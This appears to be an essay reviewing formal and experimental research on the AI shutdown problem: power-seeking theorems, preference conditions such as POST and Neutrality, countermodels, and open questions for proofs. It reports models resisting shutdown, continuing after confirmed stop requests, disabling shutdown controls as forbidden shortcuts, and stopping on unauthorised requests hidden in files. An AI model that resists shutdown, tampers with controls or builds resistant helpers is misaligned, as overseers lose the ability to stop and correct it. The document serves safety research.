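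Developers don't pick an agent's goals at random, so in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask which goals are consistent with an agent's training. These "training-compatible goals" include every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

Very different goals may explain an agent's behaviour in training equally well. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end would both explain its behaviour. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

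Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it can't get from there to any state it visited in training, so training doesn't determine the rewards of the states it can reach. Swapping the reward for shutdown with that of another reachable state doesn't change how well a goal fits the training, so the counting argument applies again. If the agent can keep returning to any of n states, and cares enough about the future, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With ten such states, this is about 91 percent.

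#### How the model scores shutdown

The result depends partly on how often the agent receives the reward for shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent receives it at every timestep forever, but in Krakovna and Kramar's, the agent receives it only once.

Suppose the agent in the table values each timestep's reward at 0.9 times the one before. Staying in a room is then worth ten times the room's reward. In the first row, shutdown is worth 10 and room A is worth 50, so the agent stays on, as it does in all the other rows.

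Subtracting 12 from every reward gives −2, −7 and −12. The best room is then worth −20 and shutdown is worth at least −12, so the agent shuts down in all six rows. Krakovna and Kramar exclude this case by assuming that no reward is negative. The subtraction would not change the agent's choices under Turner and colleagues' way of scoring shutdown.

#### Whether all the goals are equally likely

Krakovna and Kramar turn the share of goals into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to produce each compatible goal. If it isn't, the share may be a poor guide to the probability. For example, if training gave each of the first two rows of the original table a probability of 0.45, the agent would shut down 90 percent of the time, although only a third of the reward functions favour shutdown.

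Thorstad's main objection to this theorem is that the assumption is implausible. Suppose you find someone's pet albino snake unattended. You have never been in this situation, but you know that stealing is wrong, so you walk away. You wouldn't be much more likely to steal the snake if you could also use it to frighten children. Thorstad argues that current AI systems likewise learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones.

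This objection affects the proof as well as the final probability. The swap argument requires the swapped reward function to be another goal the agent could have learned. If an agent learns a general rule such as "stop when asked", it can't assign an arbitrary reward to a single unfamiliar shutdown request. A swap that changes the reward for only that request may produce a goal that fits the training perfectly but that the agent would almost never learn.

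But an agent can also learn the wrong general rule, as CoinRun illustrates. An agent rewarded mostly for finishing tasks may learn "finish the task" and follow that rule even when asked to stop. Thorstad accepts that training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more would make agents safer. His objection removes the support for the figure of n/(n + 1), but it doesn't show which rule an agent will learn.

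Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training gives the agent a goal at all. Turner and Tadepalli note that an agent trained with a reward need not pursue it.

#### When the new situation is similar

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the new situation is completely different from training. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that is known to shut down will still do so when the change is small.

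Their first result is about agents that get close to the best possible reward. Suppose every agent within 2 points of the best possible reward shuts down in fewer than 100 timesteps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every agent within 1 point then shuts down in fewer than 101 on average, provided it doesn't "play dead". An agent plays dead if it goes to a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can leave. Even a tiny change to the environment can create such a state, and the agent may then never shut down.

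A second result covers language models. Gunter and colleagues treat the model's possible inputs as states and prove a bound on how fast its probability of shutting down can fall as the inputs change.

These results give developers a reason to test agents in conditions close to deployment, but they don't explain how to get a safe agent. The first result also requires a known reward function, so it doesn't help if the agent has learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. An agent also counts as safe if it eventually shuts down, even if it resists for a while first.

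### How current models behave

Experiments on language models give some evidence about how often real systems resist shutdown. Thorstad discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2025–26), who gave thirteen models a series of problems and warned them partway through that continuing would lead to shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown about 90 percent of the time. When told to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 and o3 almost always did, but Grok 4 still resisted about 70 percent of the time. A stronger instruction, which gave shutdown priority over everything else, reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2 percent.

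Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) suggest that ambiguous instructions explain much of this behaviour. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in the three models they tested when they explained to the models how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which would be surprising if the models were trying to preserve themselves. Thorstad adds that the original experiment used only one kind of task, in which continuing did no harm.

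In October 2026, Biyani and colleagues tested newer models that could check whether a request was genuine. Across three sets of tasks, these models failed to comply in about 1 to 4 percent of cases. The highest rate for any model on any set was about 12 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, and some of these wrote that they wanted to finish their work.

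Without the check, the models resisted much more often. On one set of tasks, Qwen's rate rose to nearly half and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 percent. But models can also stop when they shouldn't. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised requests to stop in files the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never did.

#### What the rates reveal about the conditions

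Low rates of resistance don't refute the First Theorem. A model that stops when asked may prefer to stop after a request, as Thorstad suggests, or it may violate one of the theorem's conditions. It may also have recognised that it was being tested. These explanations imply different behaviour if the model had much more to gain by resisting.

High rates are also hard to interpret. A model that carries on may have misunderstood the request or thought it was fake. Most of the models that failed to comply in Biyani and colleagues' benchmark tests just continued the task, which violates the first demand of the shutdown problem but is not an attempt to prevent the button from being pressed.

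Experiments that change one feature of the situation at a time are more informative. Biyani and colleagues found that models resisted least when the shutdown request said the task had been cancelled. This fits the idea that models resist in order to finish the task, but a cancelled task is also a very clear reason to stop.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) tested ten models on office and computing tasks that offered a shortcut, usually a forbidden one. Some shortcuts involved disabling shutdown controls or taking extra resources. The models took a shortcut in about 5 percent of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases. When the experimenters blocked every permitted way to finish the task, the rate rose by about 16 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. So some models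 break rules when that is the only way to reach a goal, but this doesn't show that they value staying on in general.

A direct test of the theorems' conditions would have to give a model many related choices and vary the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, the later payoffs and the effort needed to tamper with the button. The written lotteries that Cullen and colleagues gave to language models come closest. The models fine-tuned with a conventional reward usually accepted a loss to delay shutdown, much as Thornley's theorems would predict. But that fine-tuning had taught them to choose the highest score, so the result is better evidence of what such training can produce than of how models behave without it.

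## Which open questions a proof or a counterexample could settle

Thornley expects a solution to the shutdown problem to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that agents meeting those conditions are shutdownable, and a way to train agents to meet them. A person or machine that answers exactly stated questions with proofs or counterexamples could find the conditions and the proof, but could not show that the training works.

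An exact question has to specify:

- the class of environments, for example all finite decision trees in which a shutdown signal may arrive at each timestep,
- which actions count as resisting shutdown, and
- a usefulness clause that excludes trivial agents.

No simple formula distinguishes resisting shutdown from delaying it by keeping the user satisfied, so the questions below assume that someone has already labelled each action as resisting or allowing shutdown.

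The usefulness clause matters because some agents avoid the problem trivially. Gunter and colleagues mention an agent whose rewards are all negative except the reward for shutdown, which is zero. It never resists shutdown, but it shuts down as soon as it can. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has no reason to touch the button. POST excludes the indifferent agent by requiring preferences between "many" pairs of same-length trajectories. A proof needs a more definite condition, so the clause used here is that, among lotteries of any single length, the agent maximises the expected value of some quantity v, such as money earned.

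An existence question is whether any agent meets a list of conditions, and an impossibility theorem shows that none does. A characterisation specifies which agents or environments meet them. For example, Hudson proves that if an agent has a rich enough set of actions, any goal that lets people interrupt an action halfway must reward the action regardless of its actual results.

Except where a source is named, the formal statements and countermodels below are new, and nobody has peer-reviewed them.

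### Does the First Theorem need all six conditions?

Does the First Theorem need each of its six conditions? It needs a given condition if some agent satisfies the other five and prefers U to P, but does not reliably choose Prevent.

Six small countermodels show that it needs all of them. Suppose the chance of a press is 0.1 after Prevent, 0.5 after Leave and 0.9 after Cause. The agent's utility is 1 if the button stays unpressed and 0 if someone presses it, except where the table gives another rule.

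| Condition dropped | Agent | Why it doesn't reliably choose Prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Maximises expected utility between two options, but is indifferent when it has more than two | It has three options |
| Backward Induction | Maximises expected utility, but treats all three actions as leading to the same lottery | The actions look equally good to it |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Maximises expected utility, but loses 5 for choosing Prevent or Cause | Leave is worth 0.5 and Prevent −4.1 |
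| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Gives a press 21 times its normal weight if it comes after Prevent | Leave is worth 0.5 and Prevent 0.3 |
| Transitivity | Compares expected utilities only if both lotteries record the same action at the button, and is otherwise indifferent | The three actions leave different records |
| Better Chances | Ranks lotteries by the best trajectory they could yield | Every action leaves some chance of no press |

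The agent with the extra weight calculates a weighted average, which for Prevent is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 21) = 0.3. The agent satisfies Better Chances, because a mixture of two lotteries always gets closer in value to the better one as that one becomes more likely. It is also indifferent between a certain press after Prevent and a certain press after Leave. But replacing one with the other inside a larger lottery changes the lottery's value, which violates the condition in the table.

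Thornley found it hard to see how giving up this condition or Transitivity could keep an agent shutdownable. These two agents show that giving up either one can block the theorem's conclusion, but neither agent would be safe to build. The agent that gives a press extra weight chooses Prevent if Prevent is certain to work, because there is then no press to weight. The agent that violates Transitivity is indifferent only in shutdown-influencing states, where tampering has no other effects. If tampering also takes some effort, this agent maximises expected utility instead and may make that effort to prevent a press.

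The Option Set Independence case depends on how "prefers" is defined. Thornley states the other conditions without mentioning which other options are available, because Option Set Independence makes them irrelevant. Without it, "prefers U to P" has to mean that the agent prefers U when U and P are its only options.

### Can POST coexist with Independence?

Neutral agents violate Independence, which exposes them to money pumps. This raises the question of whether an agent can satisfy POST, the usefulness clause and Independence, and still never sacrifice anything to resist shutdown.

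In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published a theorem that narrows the search. Roughly, if incomplete preferences satisfy Transitivity, Independence and continuity, some set of utility functions represents them, meaning that the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. Economists call this representation expected multi-utility.

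One such set is easy to describe. Start with v and add a constant to every trajectory of length 1, another constant to every trajectory of length 2, and so on. The set contains the function that results from each possible choice of constants:

u(t) = v(t) + c_l, where l is the length of trajectory t.

Two trajectories of the same length get the same constant, so the agent compares them by v. For trajectories of different lengths, some functions rank the shorter one higher and others rank the longer one higher, so the agent has a preferential gap between them. It therefore satisfies POST, and it satisfies Independence because each function ranks lotteries by expected utility.

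For lotteries X and Y that give length l the probabilities p_l and q_l, the difference in expected utility is

(average v of X − average v of Y) + Σ c_l(p_l − q_l).

If two lotteries give some length different probabilities, a large enough constant can make this positive or negative. The agent therefore has a preference between two lotteries only if each length has exactly the same probability in both.

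In the paperclip example, allowing and resisting shutdown give the two trajectory lengths different probabilities. This agent therefore has no preference between the two actions, although allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at each length. So POST is compatible with Independence, but satisfying both doesn't ensure that an agent allows shutdown. The agent violates ILPACS, the condition Thornley used to derive Neutrality from POST.

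The agent satisfies Negative Dominance. If it prefers X to Y, X must have a higher average v at some length, so some trajectory of X is better than some trajectory of Y of the same length. The model's set of outcomes must therefore not be one of the rich sets for which Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence.

#### Choosing at random or keeping to a default

This agent's behavior depends on how it chooses when it has no preference. Under Maximality it chooses at random, so it sometimes resists shutdown. It would do so even if resisting left it with a million fewer paperclips at every trajectory length.

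Thornley mentions an alternative, associated with the economist Truman Bewley among others, in which an agent with no preference between its options keeps to the status quo. If the default is to leave the button alone, the agent won't take any action that changes the probabilities of the different lengths. It won't resist in Evidence of Power, where survival would show that it was powerful, and it won't build the robot in Build Robot.

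But the agent also turns down useful work. Suppose an action would earn the user a million dollars but raise the chance of early shutdown from 0.100 to 0.101. The agent has no preference between this action and the default, so it keeps to the default.

Limiting the constants helps. Suppose there are two possible lengths, v is always between 0 and 10, and each utility function adds a constant between −11 and 11 to the long trajectories. POST still holds, because no difference in v is larger than 10. The agent now leaves the default only if doing so raises the average of v by more than 11 times the change in the chance of a long life.

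If tampering's only effect is to lengthen the agent's life with probability d, it can raise the average of v by at most 10d. That is less than 11d, so the agent never tampers for this reason. But it will take on a project that raises the average by 2 and changes the chance of a long life by 0.01, since 2 is more than 0.11. It would turn the project down if the chance changed by 0.2, since 2 is less than 2.2.

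This partial solution satisfies Independence, but it needs an exact definition of the default. If the default is doing nothing, the agent starts work only when the gain is large enough. If the default is whatever the agent is already doing, an agent that is blocking the button may keep blocking it. In Work or Steal, with the constants just large enough for POST, the agent sticks with its default, whether that is working or stealing. Developers could write the default themselves, but they would then have to specify a safe action for every situation.

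#### A deal that the default does not prevent

The agent can also delay its shutdown in some cases and hasten it in others. In the deal described earlier, the agent gives up 0.1 to make a press more likely in one of two equally likely situations and less likely in the other. Stop is the situation where a press is good for the agent, and Go is the other.

With the deal, the overall chance of a press is still 0.5, so the constants cancel. The average value rises from 2 to 2.7, so the agent prefers the deal to leaving the button alone, and the default doesn't stop it from accepting.

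### Can one condition block both costly resistance and news management?

Neutral agents also prefer the deal, which is a form of managing the news. No condition weaker than Neutrality can rule it out, because every neutral agent would satisfy the weaker condition too.

There is also a more general impossibility result. Suppose an agent satisfies the usefulness clause and, when two plans agree on the probability of each length, prefers a plan that is better at every length. The agent must then prefer the deal, which is worth 2.7 instead of 2 at each length. Neutrality implies the second of these conditions, and so do Independence and Transitivity together.

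To avoid this, an agent has to judge plans by something other than their average results at each length. It could compare them within each situation separately. Tampering loses the agent 0.1 in both situations, whether or not anyone presses the button, so the agent leaves the button alone. Tampering still has a better average at each length, because it makes the good situations a larger share of the outcomes of that length. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

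But this requires a rule for how finely to divide the situations. If the divisions are too coarse, the agent can still choose actions for what they are evidence of rather than for what they cause. If they are too fine, the agent may lose its reason to allow shutdown. For example, in the situation "people will switch me off unless I resist", allowing shutdown always gives a short life and resisting always gives a long one. Because the two actions never give lives of the same length, the agent has no basis for preferring to allow shutdown.

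#### Intervening on length

The agent could also intervene on length instead of conditioning on it. It would suppose that something external fixes when it shuts down, keep the probabilities of the situations the same, and compare its options at each fixed length.

The next table applies this to three cases. In Build Robot, the robot costs 10 cents. In Evidence of Power, the agent is equally likely to be strong enough to make 10 paperclips or only 2 at the second timestep, and it loses one paperclip if it resists.

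| Case | Option | Value if shutdown is fixed early | Value if shutdown is fixed late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and Go | Leave the button alone | 2 | 2 |
| Stop and Go | Make the deal | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Build Robot | Don't interfere | 2 | 3.5 |
| Build Robot | Build the robot | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Evidence of Power | Allow shutdown | 1 | 7 |
| Evidence of Power | Resist | 0 | 6 |

Not interfering with shutdown is better at both lengths in every case. Thornley points out that agents can manage the news even if they follow causal decision theory, because they only have to condition on length, not on their own actions. If the agent instead treats length as set by an outside intervention, a long life is no longer evidence that the coin landed well or that the agent is powerful.

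It also avoids the violation of Independence described earlier, in which an agent that prefers X to Y reverses its preference when each is mixed half and half with Z. If the life is fixed as long, the mixture with X is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 and the mixture with Y 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. The agent therefore still prefers the mixture with X, as long as it also knows what Z would have given in a short life.

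A general theorem would be easy to prove. If tampering lowers a plan's value at every fixed length and changes nothing else, an agent that judges plans by those values won't tamper. Defining what it means to fix the length is harder. In Build Robot, heads never leads to an early shutdown, but the agent still has to put a value on heads with an early shutdown. A lottery over trajectories doesn't contain the information needed to do this, so the agent needs a causal model of how shutdown happens.

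Intervening doesn't make the agent less reckless. In Work or Steal, the agent still steals because stealing earns a dollar more at every fixed length. Intervening also gives the agent no reason to avoid tampering that takes no effort.

### Which choice rules avoid dominated plans without trammelling?

The open question is which rules, for each class of decision trees, never select a plan that the agent ranked below another at the start, but still let the agent choose either of two options when it has a preferential gap between them.

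Petersen's theorems answer part of this question. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* leaves open the case that involves both chance and branches the agent hasn't considered. Petersen suspects that his main conclusions would still hold in that case.

Settling the question also requires a single definition of trammelling. The mule that has set off towards the hay is untrammelled by Petersen's definition, because it could have chosen the water, but trammelled by Wentworth's, because its behaviour is now fixed.

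An agent that avoids dominated plans can be dangerous even if it isn't trammelled. Suppose the agent with arbitrary constants follows Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and plans before it learns whether it is in Stop or Go. It ranks the plan of leaving the button alone in both situations below the deal, so the rule forbids that plan. Every permitted plan involves tampering with the button in at least one situation. The agent never acts against a preference, because once it knows its situation, it has no preference between tampering and leaving the button alone.

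A neutral agent faces a different conflict, because it prefers the deal only until it learns its situation. If it keeps to its plan, it tampers with the button, and if it reconsiders, it ends up following a plan it originally ranked lower. So no choice rule can make a neutral agent both avoid dominated plans and leave the button alone in every finite tree with chance events.

A proof could identify the trees in which this conflict doesn't arise. One simple class consists of trees where the agent gets only one chance to tamper and learns nothing beforehand. In these trees, if ReSIC holds, no plan that involves resisting dominates leaving the button alone. A full characterisation would also cover trees in which the agent gets news that doesn't affect which lengths are good for it.

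### In which environments is resisting shutdown costly?

Thornley argues that ReSIC holds in almost all situations. A proof would have to specify how to count situations, and whether the claim holds depends heavily on the method. Suppose there are ten possible lengths, and an independent coin toss decides whether allowing or resisting shutdown is better at each one. A given way of allowing shutdown then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being better at all ten. Thornley's argument relies on real environments being much more orderly than this, because the resources spent on resisting are usually lost whatever the length.

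It is more useful to ask which environments satisfy ReSIC. The cases above suggest a test. For a given way of resisting and a given way of allowing shutdown, let

- k_l be what resisting costs the agent at length l, and
- e_l be how much more the agent expects to achieve at length l because surviving that long after resisting is better news than surviving that long after allowing shutdown.

If the two options have the same possible lengths, allowing shutdown meets ReSIC's requirements when k_l is at least e_l at every length and greater at one or more lengths. ReSIC holds in the whole situation if every way of resisting has a counterpart that passes this test.

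The agent can make either 10 or 2 paperclips at the second timestep, depending on whether it is strong or weak. If it resists shutdown by the ordinary method described earlier and survives, it expects to make 9.2. If it allows shutdown, its chance of survival doesn't depend on its strength, so it expects to make 6 if it survives. Surviving after resisting is evidence that the agent is strong, which raises its expected output at the longer length by 3.2 paperclips. Losing one paperclip by resisting is too little to offset that gain.

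Two general results follow. If survival is no evidence about anything else the agent cares about, e_l is zero and any loss is enough, provided the agent loses something at one length or more and gains nothing at the others. If the news of survival could be worth at most 8 paperclips, as in this example, a loss of more than 8 at every length is enough. Developers could use the second result without knowing the agent's exact beliefs, but they would need an upper limit on what the news could be worth.

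The test still requires deciding which actions count as resisting. In Paperclip Factory, building over the button has a negative cost, so ReSIC fails if that action counts as resisting. If it doesn't count, ReSIC may hold, but people still can't reach the button.

### Can an agent build only successors that share its preferences?

The question is whether there is a condition C such that any agent satisfying C creates only agents that also satisfy C. An agent that never creates other agents would meet this requirement trivially, so the usefulness clause should require an agent to do at least as well as the best policy that creates only agents satisfying C.

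Hudson proves a result of this kind for agents that have a known list of the actions that create non-corrigible agents. Hudson calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create have recursively corrigible goals. Because this definition refers to itself, it is ambiguous when the chain of successors never ends. If a corrigible agent copies itself, and each copy does the same forever, one can consistently call all of them recursively corrigible or none of them. One could fix this by counting an agent as recursively corrigible unless some finite chain of successors leads to a non-corrigible one.

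POST doesn't have this property, since a neutral agent may prefer a helper that resists shutdown. One could try to extend POST so that the agent also has no preference about when its helpers shut down. In the earlier example, the resistant helper's only advantage over the obedient one is that it is more likely to still be running at the second timestep. If the agent compares the two separately for each possible shutdown time, both give 10 paperclips when the helper is still running and none when it isn't, so the agent has no reason to choose the resistant one.

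But this can stop the agent from building helpers at all. Suppose building a helper uses up one paperclip. If "never built" counts as one of the helper's possible lengths, building it only shifts probability between lengths and uses up a paperclip, which a neutral agent won't do. If "never built" doesn't count, an agent that compares options only when their lists of lengths are equal has no preference about whether to build the helper.

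Intervening on the helper's length could solve this. Building the helper loses one paperclip if shutdown comes early and gains nine if it comes late. If the agent gives a paperclip the same weight in both cases, it builds the helper and still has no reason to make it resist shutdown.

A definition of "helper" is still missing. It would have to cover a program the agent writes, an existing agent it hires and perhaps a person it pays. The agent also has to recognise which helpers satisfy C. Nayebi's undecidability result implies that no procedure can do this for every program if C includes staying corrigible forever, so the agent may have to use only exact copies of itself or other helpers it can check.

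### What no proof can settle

No theorem can show that a trained system meets the theorem's conditions. Cullen and colleagues' language models learned to choose between lengths fairly randomly, but they still often gave something up to delay shutdown. Hudson's proofs are about the best actions under a transformed goal. Hudson also considers it reasonable to think that neural networks care only about immediate rewards until training gives them longer-term goals, but only experiments can test this because it is a claim about training.

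A proof can use any definition of shutdown, but people have to decide which one describes what they want. Suppose operators stop a model in one data centre while copies of it keep running in others. The model has shut down if shutdown means that one copy receives a signal, but not if it means that the model no longer acts anywhere. A neutral agent trained on the first definition may have a reason to protect its copies.

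How much resisting shutdown costs an agent in practice also has to be measured. ReSIC requires only that resisting have some cost in the relevant situations, but several of the results above depend on how large that cost is. The rates at which models ignored shutdown requests in Biyani and colleagues' tests don't measure this, since most of those models just carried on with their work. Developers could measure it by instructing agents to disable a test switch and recording how much time and computing power the agents use. They would have to repeat the test for each new generation of agents, because a more capable agent may need much less of both.
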